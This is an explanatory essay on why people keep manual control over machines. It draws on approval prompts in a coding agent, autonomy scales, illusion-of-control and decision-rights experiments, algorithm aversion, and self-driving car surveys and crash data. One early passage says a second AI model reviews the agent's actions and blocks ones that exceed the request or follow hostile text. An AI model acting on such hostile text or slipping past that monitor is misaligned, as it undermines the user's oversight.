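# Who insists on manual control, and what it means for rules on AI agents

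## What does it mean to keep manual control, and why might someone want it?

Manual control means a person performs a task, or must approve each step of it, instead of leaving it to a machine. People keep it in cars, cockpits, hospitals and investment accounts, sometimes even where the machine performs as well or better. Regulators often require some form of it. Software that acts on a user's behalf now brings the same choice to office work.

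Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to tidy up a project. Partway through, it needs to run a command that deletes a folder. It shows her the command and runs nothing until she answers. She can approve the command once or deny it, with a comment if she likes, and some prompts also let her stop further questions about that kind of command. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in this "Manual mode" asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

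She can also turn the prompts off. In "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in her place and blocks those that go beyond her request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to follow from hostile text the agent has read. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, though Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Switching back to Manual mode takes more of a programmer's time and interrupts her more often, and the benefit depends on her reason for switching.

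### From doing it oneself to handing it over

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or making purchases. This definition doesn't specify how much a person takes part. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, points out that most agents are not fully autonomous.

For decades, engineers have graded how people and machines share work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a later scale of the same kind. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user. An operator makes the plan and the decisions, and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take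 over the agent's part at any moment. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and may have no direct way to take control. An approver has to act only when the agent meets a risk specified beforehand, and an observer only watches. Someone who does the whole task without a machine falls below the lowest level of this scale.

Manual mode is tighter than the approver's role because it requires a prompt before most consequential actions, not only the risky ones. It can also apply to a very capable agent, so wanting control doesn't necessarily mean doubting what the agent can do. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from capability. For example, a capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple one that runs calculations unsupervised in the background has a lot.

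Two phrases describe the middle of the range. With a human in the loop, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person has acted on it, as in Manual mode. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. An override is the power to step in and stop, correct or replace what the machine is doing. Legal writing often uses these terms more loosely, and Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) stress in *Humans in the Loop* how many different roles the person in the loop may have to play.

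Few people want to hand every task entirely to AI or keep every task entirely for themselves. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before, asking each about nine tasks from a pool of 45 that ranged from booking travel to support in emotional distress. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues see a general preference for such bounded autonomy, but only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final say for the person. However, the question was about how the AI should do the task and did not mention approval.

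### Four sources of the wish for control

**A person may correctly believe that their control is safer.** The programmer may know that the folder holds the only copy of a client's data, and that this isn't recorded anywhere the agent or the reviewing model could find it. She rightly expects fewer or smaller harms if she checks, which is the soundest kind of safety reason. Such beliefs affect behaviour. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought an AI was more accurate were much more likely to hand decisions to it. They updated their beliefs in the right direction after seeing new evidence, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. So someone who was right to distrust last year's agent may still distrust this year's when the original reasons no longer apply.

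Someone might want manual control because they mistakenly believe it is safer. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975), the classic account, gave that name to an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. Langer proposed that people become overconfident when games of chance include features of skilled activity, such as choice, competition, familiarity and involvement. In the last of the paper's six studies, as described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some participants learned their three lottery numbers over successive days, which made them more involved, and others learned them all at once. When offered a swap into a lottery with plainly better odds, 64% of the more involved group kept their old ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

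Later research has challenged that finding. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) argued that people may keep a ticket because they like it, or because they fear regretting giving away a winner, without thinking it more likely to win. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, choosers and non-choosers both bet an average of 18 cents when all the numbers had the same chance of winning. When the chances differed, so that choosing helped, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20. In a few experiments, choosers rated their own option slightly higher, which Klusowski and colleagues attributed to people who already believed, wrongly, that the odds were unequal. Of the participants asked before any choice, between a quarter and a third gave the options unequal odds, although the instructions had said the odds were equal.

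At least a minority of people do hold the false belief, but choice does not seem to create it. If the same holds when people use machines, overconfident users are more likely to want an approval button, but the button does not make them overconfident. These experiments tested choice but not involvement, so they don't show whether involvement creates the belief. That question matters here because answering prompts for an hour looks more like Langer's drawn-out lottery than like picking a number.

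A more ordinary cause of the same error is overrating one's own skill. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a national sample of Americans how safely they drive, and the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of the country's drivers. Only half of all drivers can be safer than the median driver, so many respondents must be wrong. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, concluded that a car that is safer than the average driver may still not be safe enough for most drivers to accept. Correcting people's view of their own driving may not help much. When Shariff and colleagues told people about this bias, their average self-rating fell by about 12 percentile points, but the safety they demanded of a self-driving car hardly changed.

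**Attachment to control** means wanting control for its own sake, even if the expected outcome is no better. The programmer may enjoy the work, want to stay good at it, or dislike having things happen in her project without her. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooperative game with an AI partner. All else being equal, they strongly preferred a partner whose behaviour they could adjust over one with hidden settings. They also judged the adjustable partner more effective, which shows how easily attachment to control mixes with the belief that it improves results. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, but this link was much weaker than the link with trust. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more desired automation,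 while each extra point of worry was associated with less than a tenth of a point less. Most of these respondents already felt positive about AI, and a more reluctant sample might give different results.

Attachment to control is far from universal. In a side arm of a chocolate-tasting experiment by Klusowski and colleagues, 152 people could pick from identical-looking chocolates or receive one at random, and 69% chose to receive one at random.

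**Accountability.** A person may want a human involved who can explain a decision, answer for it and hear an appeal. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software may want this even if they fully accept that the software predicts defaults better than any clerk. Crootof and colleagues observe that regulators often respond to worries about algorithms by putting a human in the loop. This arrangement has to serve both safety and accountability, but it can achieve one without the other. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that such set-ups often fail in ways beyond the person's control, and that the law may then make a scapegoat of whoever was in the loop. Sign-off from someone who could not have changed the outcome does little more than identify a person to blame.

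### A rule for keeping control

These considerations fit into one line. A person keeps control if

(believed own outcome − believed machine outcome) + *v* + *r* > 0

where *v* is the value of control for its own sake and *r* the value of having a person answerable, both in the same units as the outcomes. The outcomes should already count the time and effort that control costs. The bracket holds the safety reason, or the financial one where money is at stake, and it contains beliefs, which may be true or false. Either *v* or *r* can be zero, and for someone who finds decisions a burden *v* is negative.

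Suppose an investor expects to earn 5% a year alone and 6% with an automated adviser, but still manages the money alone. The bracket comes to minus one percentage point, so *v* + *r* must be worth at least one point a year. On $10,000, the investor knowingly gives up $100 a year. If the investor would actually earn 4% alone and 6% with the adviser, the real loss is two points, or $200. The investor accepted one point of that loss to keep control, but unknowingly took on the other by overestimating what they could earn alone.

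An outsider who saw only the account statements would attribute the whole $200 to love of control, which accounts for only half of it. Researchers who measure a control premium, the expected payoff people give up to keep a decision in their own hands, therefore need to know what those people believed. The investor's choice also doesn't let us separate *v* from *r*. Someone investing private savings answers to hardly anyone, so *r* is probably small. A trustee who looks after other people's pensions might make the same choice almost entirely because of *r*.

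The remedies also differ, since good information about returns could remove the misjudged point while leaving the accepted one. The rule applies to each step separately, so the programmer can let the agent edit files freely and keep control of deletions.

### How to tell the sources apart

Since the same behaviour can come from any of the four, researchers have to vary the situation and watch what changes.

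One test holds outcomes equal. When control cannot improve the result, the bracket should be zero, so any payment for control should reflect *v* or *r*. Sloof and von Siemens (2014), in *Illusion of Control and the Pursuit of Authority*, ran an unusually clean version of this test. Their 138 participants tried two paid tasks, adding numbers and counting letters, and 95% preferred adding numbers. They would then repeat one of the tasks, but the two were labeled only "Task A" and "Task B", and nobody knew which was which. Participants could bid up to 50 cents to choose the label themselves instead of leaving the choice to an equally uninformed stranger. They bid about 19 cents on average, even though choosing could not improve their chances of getting the task they preferred.

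Sloof and von Siemens also asked participants about their beliefs, which helps separate illusion from attachment. About 26% thought they were more likely than the stranger to hit on the preferred task. Another 53% thought the odds were even whoever chose, and this group still bid 15 cents on average, although more than half of its members bid nothing. That looks like attachment, perhaps with some bidding just to have something to do. Sloof and von Siemens multiplied each person's imagined advantage by the extra earnings at stake and estimated that illusion accounted for at least 44% of the money bid. A cruder comparison, between the average bid of 19 cents among all participants and 15 cents among those with correct beliefs, suggests about a fifth. Neither figure is conclusive, because the experiment did not vary beliefs at random, but both leave a good part of the bids to be explained by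 attachment. Some participants may also have doubted that outcomes were equal despite being told so, as happened in the lottery experiments.

Another test varies the machine's performance or the payment for accepting it. Someone who wants control for safety should give it up once the machine is good enough, whereas someone attached to control should keep it at any level of performance until doing so costs too much. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf varied how much participants were paid to cede control to an algorithm, both with and without information about its performance. The payment at which a person switches measures their reluctance, and the effect of the information indicates how much of that reluctance came from not knowing how well the algorithm performed.

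If people who have used a machine want less control over it than people who haven't, mistaken beliefs may partly explain the difference. Wheeler and colleagues found that respondents who had used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated. But people who like automation are also more likely to try it, and only a study that follows the same people over time, or assigns the experience at random, can rule out that explanation.

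Finally, researchers can compare what people say about manual control with what they do. Shariff and colleagues caution that their respondents were setting safety thresholds for cars they could not yet buy, and that real customers may act differently. Schaap, a researcher quoted in Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, reports that general objections to algorithms fall away in concrete situations, where people mostly consider what they stand to gain. Unlike survey answers, which take no effort to give, usage records from coding agents now show how often people keep approving actions themselves when each prompt takes a few seconds.

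## How much will people pay to decide for themselves?

In the experiment by Sloof and von Siemens, some of the participants who bid for a meaningless choice of label believed the choice would help, so their bids may reflect more than attachment to control. To measure that attachment alone, an experimenter has to remove every other reason to keep a decision, including hopes of a better result, doubts about whoever would decide instead, and the person's own taste for risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes a way to do this without asking people how much they like being in control.

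### Pricing a decision right

Their experiment has two parts. In the first, one participant, the principal, owns a project and can hand it over to another, the agent. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions and pays for an effort level between 0 and 100, which is the percentage chance of success. In one of the ten games, the cost in points is the effort squared, divided by 100. Success in that game earns the principal 220 points in the version she prefers and 190 in the version the agent prefers, while failure earns her 100.

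If she keeps the project, she does best on average with an effort of 60, which costs her 36 points. She then has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, for an average of 136. If she delegates, the agent pays for the effort and will presumably pick the other version, so she gets either 190 or 100.

Bartling and colleagues ask the principal for the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. The agent chooses an effort without seeing her answer, so a tough demand can't make the agent work harder. Her best answer is therefore the effort at which keeping control and delegating seem equally good to her. If the agent's effort is 40, delegating brings her 136 points on average, the same as keeping control, so a principal who cares only about her average winnings should demand exactly 40.

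If she demands 60, delegating would bring her 154 points on average, yet she treats it as no better than the 136 she can get alone. The 18-point difference may be what being in charge is worth to her, but it could also reflect her attitude to risk or her feelings about what the agent earns.

To settle this, the second part of the experiment shows the principal the same two gambles again, shuffled among those from the other nine games and presented as plain lotteries, with no mention of agents or delegation. For each lottery she states her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing it. A computer then draws a sure payment at random. She receives it if it is at least as high as the amount she stated, and otherwise she plays the lottery, so she does best by answering truthfully. Each lottery also pays another participant what the agent would have earned,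 which keeps any concern for the other player the same in both parts.

Say she would swap the lottery from keeping control for 120 points, and the lottery from delegating for 140. When the first came with the right to decide, she treated the two as equal. That means

120 + value of deciding = 140

and the right to decide is worth 20 points to her, or 16.7% of 120. The certainty equivalents in this example are invented, but 16.7% is also the average that Bartling and colleagues found among their 69 principals, most of them students in Zurich. Of these principals, 83% put a positive value on deciding and 16% a negative one.

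*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2020) repeated the experiment with the original instructions and software, and found no significant difference from the first results. Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people act together as the principal. Pairs that communicated well and agreed easily often had a premium close to zero, while pairs in conflict had a premium about twice that of individuals. The researchers sorted the pairs by how their discussions had gone, so they can't tell whether conflict raised the premium or whether people who are reluctant to give up decisions also argue more.

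### Betting on oneself

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) ran a simpler experiment in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether a $20 prize should depend on their own answer to one quiz question or on a partner's answer to another. Given their beliefs about who would answer correctly, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the choices if they had only wanted the money. They actually did so in 64.9%, and the average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

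But those two percentages come from different people. In a 2012 draft, Owens and colleagues reported that participants who had estimated the odds, and saw their estimates on screen as they chose, bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. The 64.9% came from 22 other participants, who gave no estimates and saw only the questions. So among people whose beliefs are known, the gap was under four percentage points. Owens and colleagues suspect that seeing the estimates discouraged people from openly choosing the worse odds, which would make the smaller gap an underestimate. But some people may simply give up control once they notice that keeping it lowers their odds.

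Participants were willing to accept slightly worse odds for control, but seldom much worse ones. When the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves in 65.8% of choices, compared with the 53.8% that their estimates justified. When the estimates were more than twenty points apart, they almost always took the better odds.

The average also doesn't show how few people paid. Owens and colleagues could work out a consistent limit for 69 participants. By their stricter method, 45 of these would pay nothing either way, 18 would pay for control and 6 would pay to avoid it. The 18 gave up about $3 each in expected winnings, in an experiment where the average bet earned about $8. The 8% figure comes from this stricter method, and the 15% figure comes from a looser one that also counts people who never chose the worse odds.

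### What the money buys

Someone who pays to keep a decision may enjoy power over others, dislike being subject to someone else's choices, or want to carry out their own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by changing who the agent was in the game designed by Bartling and colleagues. In one version, a computer program replaced the agent. The principal then had no power over anyone and no other person's decisions to avoid, so any remaining premium for control must come from the wish to implement one's own decision, which Ferreira and colleagues call self-reliance. In another version, the program decided on behalf of a passive human, so a principal who kept control again had power over someone. In both France and Japan, self-reliance was the only significant motive.

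The original experiment is also evidence against power as the main motive. Principals in Zurich valued the decision more when their interests matched the agent's. If they mainly enjoyed imposing their will, they should have valued it more when interests clashed.

The evidence on whether people value independence from others is mixed. Freundt, Herz and Kopp introduced a more direct measure in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026). They adjusted the prize in one of two lotteries until a participant found both equally attractive, so that choosing between them had no practical value. They then asked how much the participant would pay to pick one instead of leaving the pick to another person. The 1,422 participants, recruited online, would pay an average of 5% of the lottery's expected value. About 54% would pay to choose, 19% would pay nothing either way, and 27% would pay to have the other person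 choose for them.

When a coin toss replaced the other person, the average payment fell by half. This suggests that people mind being subject to someone else's decision, contrary to what Ferreira and colleagues found. The tasks may explain the difference, since a principal running a project has her own plan to carry out, while picking between two equally good lotteries leaves very little room for self-reliance. In both experiments, people still paid part of the premium when no human would take over. However, the coin and the program both acted at random, and people may feel differently about handing a task to a machine that is good at it.

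*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2020) gave participants a choice that did not affect the outcome. Those who had solved a logic puzzle could either accept the same solution from a helper or pay to insist on their own. About a fifth insisted, and they were willing to pay €2.10 on average, about 26% of the bonus for solving the puzzle.

About 25% insisted when the helper would find out. This share stayed the same when the helper also learned that their solution was correct, so they weren't trying to prove their competence. When the helper would not find out, the share fell to about 14%, which was still more than Lübbecke and Schnedler could attribute to mistakes. It seems that some people want to have produced the answer themselves, while others want to show that they don't welcome interference. The first group would presumably feel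 the same about unrequested help from software, but the second may not care about making that point to software.

In an experiment by Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, participants could lose control without anyone else gaining it. It was modeled on contracts that let an electricity company switch off a household's air conditioner when the grid is under strain. Suppose an hour of cooling is worth $3 to a household and normally costs $0.75, with a 10% chance that the company switches it off. A household that cares only about cooling and money should pay a flat fee of up to

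0.9 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3 = $0.975

an hour to avoid the risk. In the laboratory, Korting used extra time on a word-search puzzle in place of cooling, and participants named flat fees 9–32% above the neutral level on average. In the household's case, that would mean paying between $1.06 and $1.29. The premium was positive for 76% of participants, and it grew almost in proportion to both the stakes and the probability of losing control.

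But attachment may not explain the whole premium. Based on the reasons participants gave, Korting thought they overestimated how useful it would be to keep the option open. If so, part of the premium came from mistaken beliefs about outcomes, even though no one misjudged a rival decision-maker.

### Handing over to an algorithm

Research on algorithms began with the different question of why people ignore forecasts that are better than their own. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants watch an algorithm or a human make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and then choose whose forecasts to rely on. Participants who had seen the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who had made the same mistake. The term "algorithm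 aversion" now covers any choice of human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

Much of this may come from mistaken beliefs about algorithms. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume, often incorrectly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Someone who expects an algorithm to keep repeating an error has a sensible reason to stop using it.

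Later experiments in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) come closer to measuring attachment to control. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. According to the abstract, this held even when they could make only severely restricted changes. If people wanted to adjust the forecasts purely for accuracy, tight limits should have deterred many of them. The result is consistent with people wanting some say in the outcome and apparently being satisfied with a little control. It doesn't rule out a safety reason, though, since even a small correction is useful to someone who expects the algorithm to make occasional errors.

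Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), by contrast, argued in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, citing the everyday use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. They noted that companies selling algorithmic advice, such as the clothing service Stitch Fix, often work hard to make it look human. In the most common advice experiment, a participant receives a recommendation and then makes the final judgement. According to the 2025 conference abstract *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, most such studies find either a preference for advice labeled as algorithmic or no difference.

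Control helps reconcile these findings. People who take an algorithm's advice still make the decision themselves, whereas people who have to commit to its forecasts give up that control. They could therefore rate an algorithm above a human adviser and still refuse to let it decide. Another possible explanation is that aversion depends on having seen the algorithm make mistakes, which doesn't happen in every advice study.

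Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that any general dislike of AI is small. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found that consumers responded to AI less favourably by about a fifth of a standard deviation, usually considered a small effect. The effect was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. The other review, by Qin, Lu and colleagues, covered 163 studies and found that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and think the task doesn't need to be tailored to them, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). The reviews disagree about robots. Robots drew the most negative responses in the first review, but in the second, people appreciated them more than intangible algorithms.

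Neither review shows that people are becoming less attached to control. The second compared how people react to AI with how they react to other humans, and a job applicant who prefers a human recruiter to an AI one doesn't control either. A person can come to trust AI as much as any colleague and still want to make their own decisions.

Changing how people encounter an algorithm can reduce their aversion to it. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 32 experiments that tried to reduce aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting worked best, at 0.55. They consider telling people how many others found the algorithm useful one of the most promising approaches. This gives people a reason to expect better results but no extra control.

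### From small change to real decisions

The sums in these experiments are tiny. On average, participants in the quiz experiment gave up between $0.62 and $1.19, and those Freundt and colleagues recruited online gave up less than seven pence. People might spend that much out of curiosity, or to make a dull session more interesting.

When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled too, and Korting found a similar pattern. This is the best evidence that the premium carries over to larger decisions as a percentage of the stakes, rather than as a small fixed sum that would hardly matter outside the laboratory. But the evidence covers a narrow range. Doubling the payoffs in Zurich added only about 19 points to the premium, a little more than one Swiss franc, which is too little to conclude that the same students would give up a sixth of their pensions.

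Student samples seem to be less of a problem. Freundt and colleagues found a positive average premium among both their online participants and 123 laboratory students, who played for higher stakes. The students' average was lower, at 43 points rather than 67, and the median student paid nothing. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students, a real decline at higher stakes could easily have gone undetected.

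Freundt and colleagues think their 5% is lower than earlier estimates because their method better excludes other motives, such as uncertainty about what the other person will do. If so, 5% is a better guide than 17% to how much people value deciding for its own sake, at least when choosing between lotteries. The higher figures may be closer to what people would pay when they also have their own work to do.

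All these experiments measure willingness to pay for one decision at a time. Freundt and colleagues note that if autonomy resembles other goods, each additional choice may be worth less to someone who already has plenty. The programmer from the earlier example might pay to approve the first command of the day but pay to avoid approving the fiftieth. Freundt and colleagues also found that willingness to pay was unrelated to scores on the questionnaires psychologists use to measure how much control people want or feel they have. A survey in which most people say they want to stay in control is therefore little evidence of what they would give up for it.

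### Mistake or legitimate preference?

Losing money through overconfidence makes a person worse off by their own standards. Owens and colleagues argue that giving up money for control is different, because the person may be getting something they value in return. Economists don't usually consider it a mistake to pay more for something you value, such as a window seat.

Much of the behaviour looks like an ordinary preference. In the quiz experiment, 82% of participants chose as if they had a fixed limit on what they would pay for control. The principals in Zurich saw the gambles that would result from keeping control and from delegating it, and could change their choices before confirming them. Those who paid more in one game also tended to pay more in others, although the link was moderate. But Korting's evidence that people overrate open options, and the drop in self-reliance when the odds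 were on the screen, suggest that some of the premium depends on people not looking closely at the price.

Freundt and colleagues also point out that their method shows only that people value choosing once they have been offered the choice. Some of the same people might have been happier if they had been assigned one of the lotteries without being asked, and no experiment of this kind can detect that. By the same reasoning, a user who would protest at losing an approval button might never have missed it if the software had come without one.

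The case for respecting the premium is strongest when people spend their own money on their own decisions, as nearly all of these participants did. Buffat and colleagues point out that an organisation cares mostly about the outcome, not about whether a manager enjoys deciding. A manager who refuses to delegate to someone better informed gets the satisfaction of control, while the firm bears most of the cost.

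## Do drivers want the wheel for safety?

Drivers who insist on steering accept a risk on behalf of passengers, cyclists and everyone else on the road. So it matters more than in a laboratory game whether they want control because they expect fewer crashes or because they like having it. Enough Americans have now ridden in self-driving cars for researchers to check whether riders still want to be able to take over.

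Drivers do seem to want the wheel for safety. In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala report on the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, about 7% of whom had ridden in a self-driving car. Three in four respondents wanted to be able to take manual control of such a car "if something goes wrong", and past riders wanted this as much as everyone else. But nearly 72% of past riders would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car, compared with 21% of people who had never ridden in one. Having ridden in one predicted comfort better than age, sex, education or income did.

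### Trusting the car and still wanting the wheel

If three in four past riders want a way to take over and 72% are comfortable riding alone, the two shares add up to 147%, so at least 47% must be in both groups. That 47% is about two-thirds of the comfortable riders. A general fear of the car can't explain why riders in both groups want an override.

Drivers could still want the wheel for safety, since even people who expect a safe trip may want a way to take over in an emergency. The phrase "if something goes wrong" also builds the danger into the question. Once the machine has failed, its expected outcome is already bad, so under the rule for keeping control, even someone with no attachment to control should want to step in. Someone who just dislikes being driven by a computer would give the same answer, so the survey answers don't show which motive a driver has.

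The wording also assumes that passengers can recognise when something has gone wrong. In a made-up example, a car fails dangerously on 10 trips in a million, and passengers could prevent 5 of the resulting crashes. If passengers also mistook a normal manoeuvre for a failure on 100 trips, and caused a crash on 10 of those, the override would add 5 crashes overall. Someone who thinks only of the 5 prevented crashes wants the override for safety but is wrong about its effect. A survey could better measure attachment to manual control by asking whether people would want the controls even if using them prevented no crashes.

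The gap in comfort is also hard to interpret, because people who already trusted the technology were more likely to try it. The same problem affects a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of others (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Comparing cities helps a little, because few people choose a city for its taxis. *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* (Kothari) reports more acceptance in cities where Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates. But Waymo may have picked cities that were already more accepting. It also operates in Los Angeles, yet most of the 1,280 county residents surveyed in spring 2026 doubted the safety of such services, and only 5% had recently used one (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless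 Cars*, 2026).

Whatever made past riders more trusting, their extra trust did not come with a weaker wish to take over.

### A wheel at no extra cost

Two older surveys asked about manual controls without mentioning emergencies. In *Motorists' Preferences for Different Levels of Vehicle Automation*, Schoettle and Sivak (2016) asked 618 licensed American drivers whether a completely self-driving vehicle should still have a steering wheel and pedals, or some other controls, so that a driver could take over "if desired". They found that 94.5% said yes, compared with 96.2% the year before.

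At least 26 of the people who wanted a wheel were not worried about safety. About 60 respondents were "not at all concerned" about riding in a completely self-driving vehicle, but only about 34 turned down the controls. By the same arithmetic, nearly two-thirds or more of those who preferred a completely self-driving car for themselves also wanted controls in it.

That looks like attachment to the wheel, but the sample is small and the question made it easy to say yes. Respondents didn't have to pay for the wheel or give up any space for it. The result therefore shows that 95% would accept free controls, which is a much weaker finding than if 95% had said they would refuse a car without them.

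In 2016 the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book also surveyed American drivers. *American Drivers Still Have Plenty of Concerns About Self-Driving Cars* (Mukherjee, 2016) reported that 80% wanted the option of taking manual control of a driverless car, and 64% preferred to be in full control at all times. Yet nearly 60% said they would buy a car that could at least drive itself until it asked for help, so more than a fifth of respondents must have given both answers. When respondents had to choose between personal control and collective safety, 51% put control first and 49% put safety first. This question comes closer to testing how attached people are to control. But collective safety includes the safety of strangers, so some of the 51% may have chosen control for their own safety, believing they were safer at the wheel.

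### Help is more welcome than replacement

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, asks about fear more directly. In its January 2025 survey of 888 drivers, 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, 61% were afraid to ride in one and 26% were unsure (Kothari, 2025, *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis*). *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma) adds that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

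However, 64% of the same drivers would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking on their next car. This system overrides the driver by braking on its own when it detects an imminent collision, so someone who valued control purely for its own sake should dislike it. Most drivers apparently want the machine to step in when they make a mistake, and most respondents in the 2026 survey wanted to step in when the machine makes one. A wish for backup explains both answers better than attachment to control does, although emergency braking takes away very little control, and only for a moment.

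The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has surveyed about 2,000 U.S. drivers a year since 2019 on their attitudes to each level of automation. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must stay in control at all times. At Level 3, the car does all the driving until it prompts the driver to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under some conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) shows that drivers increasingly preferred Level 2, trusted it and felt safe with it, while their trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell.

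A subset of 316 drivers answered at both ends of this period. The number who preferred Level 4 or 5 fell from 107 to 80, and the number who preferred Level 2 rose from 76 to 100. These drivers may not represent the whole country, but the shift happened within the same group.

Level 2 is the most automation a driver can have without giving up control, and drivers' answers suggest that it is popular more for safety than from attachment to control. Levels 2 and 3 were the levels at which most drivers said they would feel safest. At every level, more drivers worried about malfunction than about anything else. For Level 2 in 2025, 47.2% were very or extremely concerned about malfunction and 32.6% about lack of control. For Level 5, concern about malfunction reached 80.6%. But people may also call a car safe because they like being in charge of it. Familiarity may play a part too, since drivers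 can buy Level 2 cars but not Level 5 ones.

Attitudes to other vehicles help to separate these explanations. Between 2019 and 2025, drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated taxis and buses, as well as fully automated cars of their own. Falling trust in the technology can explain the decline for taxis and buses, but attachment to driving can't, because passengers don't drive them.

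### How much safer would the car have to be?

If drivers want control for safety, a safe enough machine should persuade them to give it up. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones. By comparing the risks that equal shares of each group accepted, they estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

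Such demands hardly changed when Shariff and colleagues lowered people's ratings of their own driving, so the overconfidence that Nees pointed to probably isn't the main reason for them. A driver's rank also doesn't show how much safer they are than other drivers. Someone who really is safer than 76% of the country's drivers might crash half as often as the average driver or only slightly less often. To decide whether to hand over the wheel, that driver needs to compare crash rates.

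Some refusals seem to have little to do with crashes. In March 2026, the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report polled 2,081 Americans about robotaxis. According to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*, 53% were unwilling to use one and another 26% would not consider it. When the question described the cars as completely safe, those shares fell to 42% and 22%. The total fell from 79% to 64%, so roughly four in five of those who had rejected robotaxis apparently still did.

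Taken literally, these answers mean that safety explains only a small part of the resistance. But respondents may not have believed in a perfectly safe car, much as some participants in the lottery experiments doubted that the odds were equal. The answers are also poor evidence of attachment to control, because the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a taxi that someone else drives. These respondents may have wanted a human driver, or had no use for taxis. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* reports that only 19% in the same poll would choose the driverless cab because of a $5 price difference.

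### What the crash records show

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to compare their safety record with these demands. The main peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo reports that the cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

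Newer figures from Waymo cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They show 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. Crashes with serious injuries were down 95%, but this is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 Waymo estimated for human drivers. Two more would have brought the reduction down to about 91%. Deaths are rarer still, so this mileage provides much less evidence about them.

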